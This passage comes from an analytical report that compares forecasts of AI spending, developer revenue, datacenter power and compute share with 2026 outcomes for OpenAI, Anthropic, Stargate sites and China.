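However, the four companies' total leaves out other builders, including Oracle, SpaceX (which now owns xAI), smaller cloud companies and all of China. It also leaves out projects that a company uses but mostly doesn't own. Meta, for example, will lease datacenters in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41B, but it owns only 20% of the projects. Accounting choices also affect the total. A July estimate by the data company FactSet came to nearly $800B for 2026 because it counted finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings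 Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

Dean's 2025 figures allow a rough conversion from these four companies' capex to worldwide AI hardware spending. He worked from $320B of announced budgets at the four companies and $275B of AI hardware purchases worldwide. If that ratio has held, capex of $730B in 2026 implies about $630B of AI hardware, a quarter more than the $500B in his forecast. Comparing $730B directly with $600B gives a similar excess of about a fifth. Both comparisons are rough, but they suggest that spending is ahead of the forecast.

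| | Forecast | Outcome | Like for like? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's revenue, 2025 | $14B | about $13B (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Leader's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18B | about $20B (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Leader's revenue, 2026 | $45B | about $53B (Anthropic), $34B (OpenAI), both estimated | Yes for OpenAI; Anthropic includes platform fees |
| Leader's annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $55B | $81B (Anthropic, October), $50B (OpenAI, November) | Yes for OpenAI; Anthropic includes platform fees |
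| Leader's compute cost, 2025 | $16B | about $17B (OpenAI) | Yes |
| Leader's compute cost, 2026 | $40B | $50B (OpenAI, planned) | Yes |
| Leader's valuation, end of 2026 | $2.5T | $1.28T (Anthropic, November) | Yes |
| AI datacenter spending, 2025 | $400B | $400–450B (capex of four companies, estimated) | No |
| AI datacenter spending, 2026 | $600B | $720–740B (guidance of four companies) | No |
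| AI datacenter spending, 2027 | $1T | $1–1.3T (outside estimates of company capex) | No |

### How companies are paying for it

Until recently, the largest builders could pay for datacenters out of their profits, but that is now much harder. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running its business and paying for capex. Fitzgerald counts $62B of it across the four companies over the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209B a year earlier. For the third quarter alone, 王 reports outflows of $33.5B at Amazon, $9.1B at Alphabet (Google's parent) and $2.1B at Meta, and an inflow of $18.6B at Microsoft. Alphabet's outflow includes a $5.2B European Union fine and the cost of a stock of AI chips that it plans to sell.

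The rating agency S&P Global expects Oracle, SpaceX and the four companies to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. They have to cover the shortfall from savings, borrowing or share sales. Companies with steady profits and high credit ratings can borrow fairly cheaply. Smaller datacenter developers can't, and investors worry that rising interest rates will make their debt unaffordable, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

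AI developers rely more on selling shares. Anthropic raised $65B from private investors in May and $81.3B in its November listing. SpaceX raised $85.7B in June, and OpenAI has indicated it will probably list in 2027. Some of this money comes from the developers' suppliers. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD agreed to put $26B into Anthropic's listing, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5B with Google and $44.9B with Microsoft.

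### Whether revenue will cover the spending

OpenAI's results are the sceptics' clearest evidence. The company made an operating loss of about $10.9B in the third quarter on revenue of just over $10B, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), and its sales then stopped growing.

Anthropic's finances are stronger, but its margin is thin. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that spending on extra computing turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974M into a third-quarter loss. Anthropic's reported net loss of $104B for the first nine months is mostly a $94B accounting adjustment. Revenue growth slowed from more than 100% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third, and the company expects it to keep slowing.

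Anthropic has signed $900.9B of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and some of the contracts require payment even if it doesn't use the capacity. The cloud companies are building partly because of such contracts. If AI developers can't pay, the losses spread to their suppliers, and Alphabet alone has $924B of its own purchase commitments. You and Bye describe how developers could run short of money. Coding agents became good enough for wide use in late 2025, and the revenue growth that followed may slow once most potential customers have them, much as OpenAI's growth slowed after the launch of ChatGPT.

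One counterargument is that customers still want more computing than the companies can supply. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said so in October. Microsoft lowered its 2026 guidance only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Cloud revenue in the third quarter grew 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Negative cash flow is also normal early in a building boom, because companies pay for datacenters up front and earn the money back over years. In autumn 2025, sceptics doubted that OpenAI could reach $30B of revenue in 2026 or Anthropic $15B, but both companies are on course to beat those figures.

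The size of the gap depends on how long the equipment lasts. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers over six years. On that basis, the four companies' spending since the start of 2024 costs them about $235B a year. Spread over Dean's four years, it costs about $350B a year. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market is approaching $200B a year. Some of the equipment also earns money from advertising and ordinary cloud services, so current spending is not wildly out of line with sales. Another $1T of spending in 2027 would raise the yearly cost to about $400B even over six years, before electricity and staff. AI revenue would have to double to match that.

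Anthropic's ability to pay for the computing it has contracted depends heavily on its growth over the next year or so. About $71B falls due in the twelve months from October 2026, less than its current annualized revenue. Another $381B follows by the end of 2030, or $117B a year. In the third quarter Anthropic nearly broke even with $1.70 of revenue per dollar spent on computing. At that ratio, covering $117B a year would take about $200B of annual revenue, 2.5 times the October rate. FutureSearch's central forecast is annualized revenue of $128B by May 2027, with an 80% interval of $92B to $188B. If revenue kept growing on that path it could reach $200B well before 2030, but if it leveled off, as OpenAI's did this autumn, Anthropic would be unable to pay for its computing out of sales.

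## 2025 and 2026: Stargate, other datacenters and China against the power forecast

Much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic have contracted will come from unfinished datacenters. Companies announce gigawatts years before they can use them, so only operating capacity can be compared with Dean's power forecast.

Some published figures also give IT power, the peak draw of the servers and networking equipment alone, while others give facility power, which includes cooling and other building loads as well. At the large Texas sites described below, facility power is about 1.4 times IT power. Dean's gigawatt figures cover the whole datacenter, so they are facility power.

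### Stargate

Stargate began as a venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. According to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (January 2025), the venture would invest $500B over four years in US computing for OpenAI, including $100B immediately. Its capacity target was 10 GW by 2029.

In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop up to 4.5 GW for more than $300B over five years. That September, OpenAI (2025) announced five new sites, bringing the plans to nearly 7 GW and over $400B. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reported in April that the company had passed 10 GW, adding more than 3 GW in 90 days. These gigawatts are signed contracts, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026), and Stargate had become a brand name for all of OpenAI's datacenter plans. In August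 OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). AI 2027 projects that OpenBrain will use the same amount of power in total in December 2027.

Operating capacity is far smaller. When OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 GW, its only running Stargate site in the US, at Abilene in Texas, had about 0.3 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* listed seven US sites that month. The table combines its planned figures with later news:

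| Site | Planned power | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Running; last two of eight buildings probably opened around November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Under construction; nothing running in July |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Under construction; delayed |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Under construction; nothing running in July |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Under construction |
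| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Under construction |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 GW | Under construction; no known completion date |

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks the Texas campus using satellite images and company statements. Each building has 103 MW of IT power. The first opened in September 2025, 16 months after land clearing began. Oracle confirmed this September that it had delivered six buildings, or 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1, based on the seven months Building 3 took to go from a similar stage to operation. That would bring the site to 824 MW of IT power and about 1 million H100 equivalents.

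Other sites have fallen behind OpenAI's first schedule. In September 2025 the company expected Lordstown to open in 2026, and said Lordstown and Milam together could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, by March 2027. By April 2026, Epoch AI did not expect Milam to be complete until late 2028. The New Mexico site had a delay that same month, according to *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI had also mentioned a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene, but Epoch AI projects no growth there beyond the eight buildings.

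Most of these sites broke ground in the second half of 2025. If they matched Abilene's pace, their first buildings would open by mid-2027 and their last in 2028. The first building on the campus leased in August would be ready in December 2027 at the earliest. Stargate's sites will therefore supply only part of what OpenAI needs to match OpenBrain's 10 GW on time.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's power

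OpenAI gets most of its computing from other datacenters, rented from companies such as Microsoft and CoreWeave. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said its total capacity was 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI shows clear compute and revenue scaling to soothe investor worries*. Abilene provided about a tenth of the 2025 capacity. Epoch AI thinks these figures are 90% likely to be IT power, since otherwise they would imply surprisingly few chips.

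OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Anthropic expects to have more than 3.5 GW by the end of 2026 and aims to double that in 2027, according to its amended filing for a stock market listing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic招股文件显示，2026年底算力规模预计超3.5吉瓦，明年目标翻倍* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives 5 GW for 2026, 9.5 GW for 2027 and over 15 GW for 2028. Parekh's figures for 2026 and 2027 are about 1.4 times those in the filing, so the filing may count IT power and Parekh facility power.

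| | OpenBrain | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 2 GW | 1.9 GW | about 1.4 GW |
| End of 2026 | 6 GW in the scenario, 4.6 GW from Dean's totals | 5–6 GW (outside forecasts from May) | over 3.5 GW (company forecast) |
| End of 2027 | 10 GW | "low double-digit" GW (company forecast) | about 7 GW (company target) |

The forecast of 2 GW for late 2025 was good. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW is IT power, its facilities could draw about 2.7 GW, somewhat more than OpenBrain's. To grow from 1.9 GW to 10 GW by the end of 2027, OpenAI's capacity would have to increase 2.3x a year. It roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025.

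OpenAI's forecast for 2027 is less certain than it was in the spring. After the US elections in November, the company discussed revising its capacity expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Anthropic has also contracted for more capacity than it has running. It has secured up to 5 GW from Amazon but expected just under 1 GW of that to be running by the end of 2026. By June 30 it had also signed $321.4B of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

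### The leading company's share

Dean expects the leading company's share of the world's AI computing to rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% in December 2027. Steady growth would put it near 8% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI already had 10–15% by then, so computing was more concentrated than Dean's forecast implies.

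The range is wide because it depends on how long chips take to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20M H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16M were running, and OpenAI's estimated 1.74M H100e were 11% of them. If it takes two quarters, 12M were running and OpenAI's share was nearly 15%. Counting the computing that Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25%.

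In an illustrative case from Epoch AI, the top companies quadruple their computing every year while the world's triples. OpenAI's share would then grow from 11% to 19% by the end of 2027, near the top of Dean's range. Quadrupling in 2026 would give OpenAI about 7M H100e by the end of the year, which is about what Dean's leading company uses on average in the first quarter of 2027.

OpenAI may not have been the largest user. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, had 1.58M H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.0M to 2.6M. The split of computing among the other companies already differs from Dean's forecast. He expected xAI to keep all its computing and reach a 12% share in 2027. Instead, xAI agreed this year to rent its whole Colossus 1 datacenter and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, for up to $15B a year.

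### World and US totals

Chip counts give a rough check on Dean's world totals of 15 GW at the end of 2025 and 29 GW at the end of 2026. OpenAI's fleet needs about 1,100 W of IT power per H100e. If the rest of the world's chips are similar, the 16M H100e running at the end of 2025 drew about 17 GW of IT power and 24 GW of facility power. If only 12M were running, the figures would be 13 GW and 18 GW.

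Either way, Dean's 15 GW looks too low. His chip count was about right, but he underestimated the power needed per chip. Epoch AI puts the IT equipment alone at about 1,450 W per H100 and 2,090 W per B200, more than the 1,000 W and 1,700 W per chip that Dean allows for the whole facility.

The gap should be larger at the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects the world's AI computing to grow two- to threefold in 2026. Growth at that rate from 16M H100e, with the new chips at the B200's wattage, would bring facility power to about 43–61 GW, compared with Dean's 29 GW. The lower half of that range is more plausible because the calculation leaves out retirements and assumes that chips go into service on schedule. Even in the lower half, the world would need less than 20 GW of new AI capacity in 2027 to reach Dean's 62 GW.

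Dean's wattage for 2027 looks more accurate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6M H100e for the site. The planned facility power is 2.0 GW, or about 550 W per H100e, which matches Dean's figure for new chips in 2027, though the site won't be complete until late 2028.

Dean projects about 50 GW for the United States by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, written in late 2025, forecasts 20 to 30 GW. This forecast counts only AI datacenters and apparently covers whole facilities, since Epoch AI compares it with national power generation. It starts from about 5 GW in use at the time, which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later figures. Those show that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 3.3 GW of IT power at the end of 2025, or about 4.6 GW of facility power. Even if some of that was abroad, 5 GW leaves very little for Google, Meta,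 Microsoft and everyone else. The forecast of 20 to 30 GW is therefore probably too low as well. Anthropic expects the US AI sector to need at least 50 GW "over the next several years", which matches Dean's total but not necessarily his date.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast in October that the world will add about 50 GW of datacenters in 2027, compared with 33 GW in Dean's forecast. They discuss the figure as part of the AI buildout, but it probably includes ordinary datacenters, because they compare it to all the datacenter capacity that existed through 2024, and Dean attributes only 9 GW of that to AI. They don't specify whether they mean IT or facility power. If AI accounts for two thirds of the 50 GW, the AI addition matches Dean's 33 GW.

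Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter thought SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast of 43 GW was too aggressive and expected about 25 GW, which he called a hunch. In reply, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point to 40 campuses with more than 24 GW due in 2027, most of which are over half built and already have cooling and electrical equipment outside. Several hundred other sites are also at an advanced stage, so Gerstner would be right only if hardly anything opened beyond the 40 or if large delays were widespread among them. SemiAnalysis has an interest in defending its forecast because it sells the underlying data, but its evidence is much better than a hunch.

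### Limits on building

Connecting a large site to the grid can take years, so four of the seven Stargate sites plan to generate power on site. At Shackelford, the energy company VoltaGrid received a permit in November for 620 gas engines with 2.6 GW of capacity. Its previous permit, for 0.7 GW, covered less than half of the campus's needs, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, an article by Thomas (2026). The new permit does not guarantee that the engines will arrive on time, and SemiAnalysis reports late deliveries and a shortage of workers at many sites.

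Texas had just resumed approving such plants after a two-month pause, and within days it approved about 5 GW, bringing the total for datacenters in the state to 26 GW. The pause did not stop work on existing projects. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* counted nearly $90B of datacenters under construction in Texas in August. But the state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing all datacenter permits until new safeguards are in place.

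Opposition has spread well beyond Texas. In a Gallup poll in March, 71% of American adults opposed AI datacenters in their area, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you*. On November 3, the industry lost nearly all of the 41 datacenter measures on local ballots in 10 states, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Two days later, OpenAI promised to pay for all the electricity and related infrastructure at future US campuses that it owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). As worded, the pledge excludes campuses that other companies run for OpenAI, which so far are most of its campuses.

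Local restrictions will probably matter more after 2027, because builders have already started on most of the capacity due next year. Chips could be the tighter limit in 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think that memory and processor manufacturing may replace datacenters and power as the main constraint in 2027–28. Dean expected memory to run short before 2028, but not processors. If processors also run short, some of the new datacenters will stand partly empty, and power use will grow more slowly than construction suggests.

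### China

China has the opposite problem, with plenty of electricity and too few good chips. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that the Horinger datacenter in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest for AI, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work per watt.

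In the AI 2027 scenario, DeepCent's site at Tianwan has 2M H100e and 2 GW by February 2027. In May, Epoch AI reported a target of about 1.4M H100e for Colossus 2. If Colossus 2 has reached that target, Horinger has about 100,000 H100e, a twentieth of the fictional site's total. Even at twice the scenario's power per H100e, Horinger would need 0.2 GW. China could probably supply 2 GW to a single campus, but filling it by February would take a large part of the country's chip stock.

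Dean's forecast that China would keep about 12% of the world's AI computing also looks too high. Europe 2031 puts China's share at 5%, less than half of that. If the world has 40M H100e at the end of 2026, as Dean projects, 5% is 2M, so all of China would have only as much as the scenario's single site.

The two shares aren't quite comparable, because Europe 2031 divides computing by region, while Dean's share for China includes half of the computing outside China and the United States. In his figures, that addition made up about a third of China's total in 2024 and falls to about a fifth by 2027. Without it, China would still have around 10% in 2027.

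Chinese companies' access to those foreign datacenters is now less secure. Since November 19, a US rule has required licenses for advanced AI chips in datacenters that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Dean's forecast relies on weak enforcement, so strict enforcement of this rule would push China's share in 2027 further below his forecast, unless Huawei can make up the difference.
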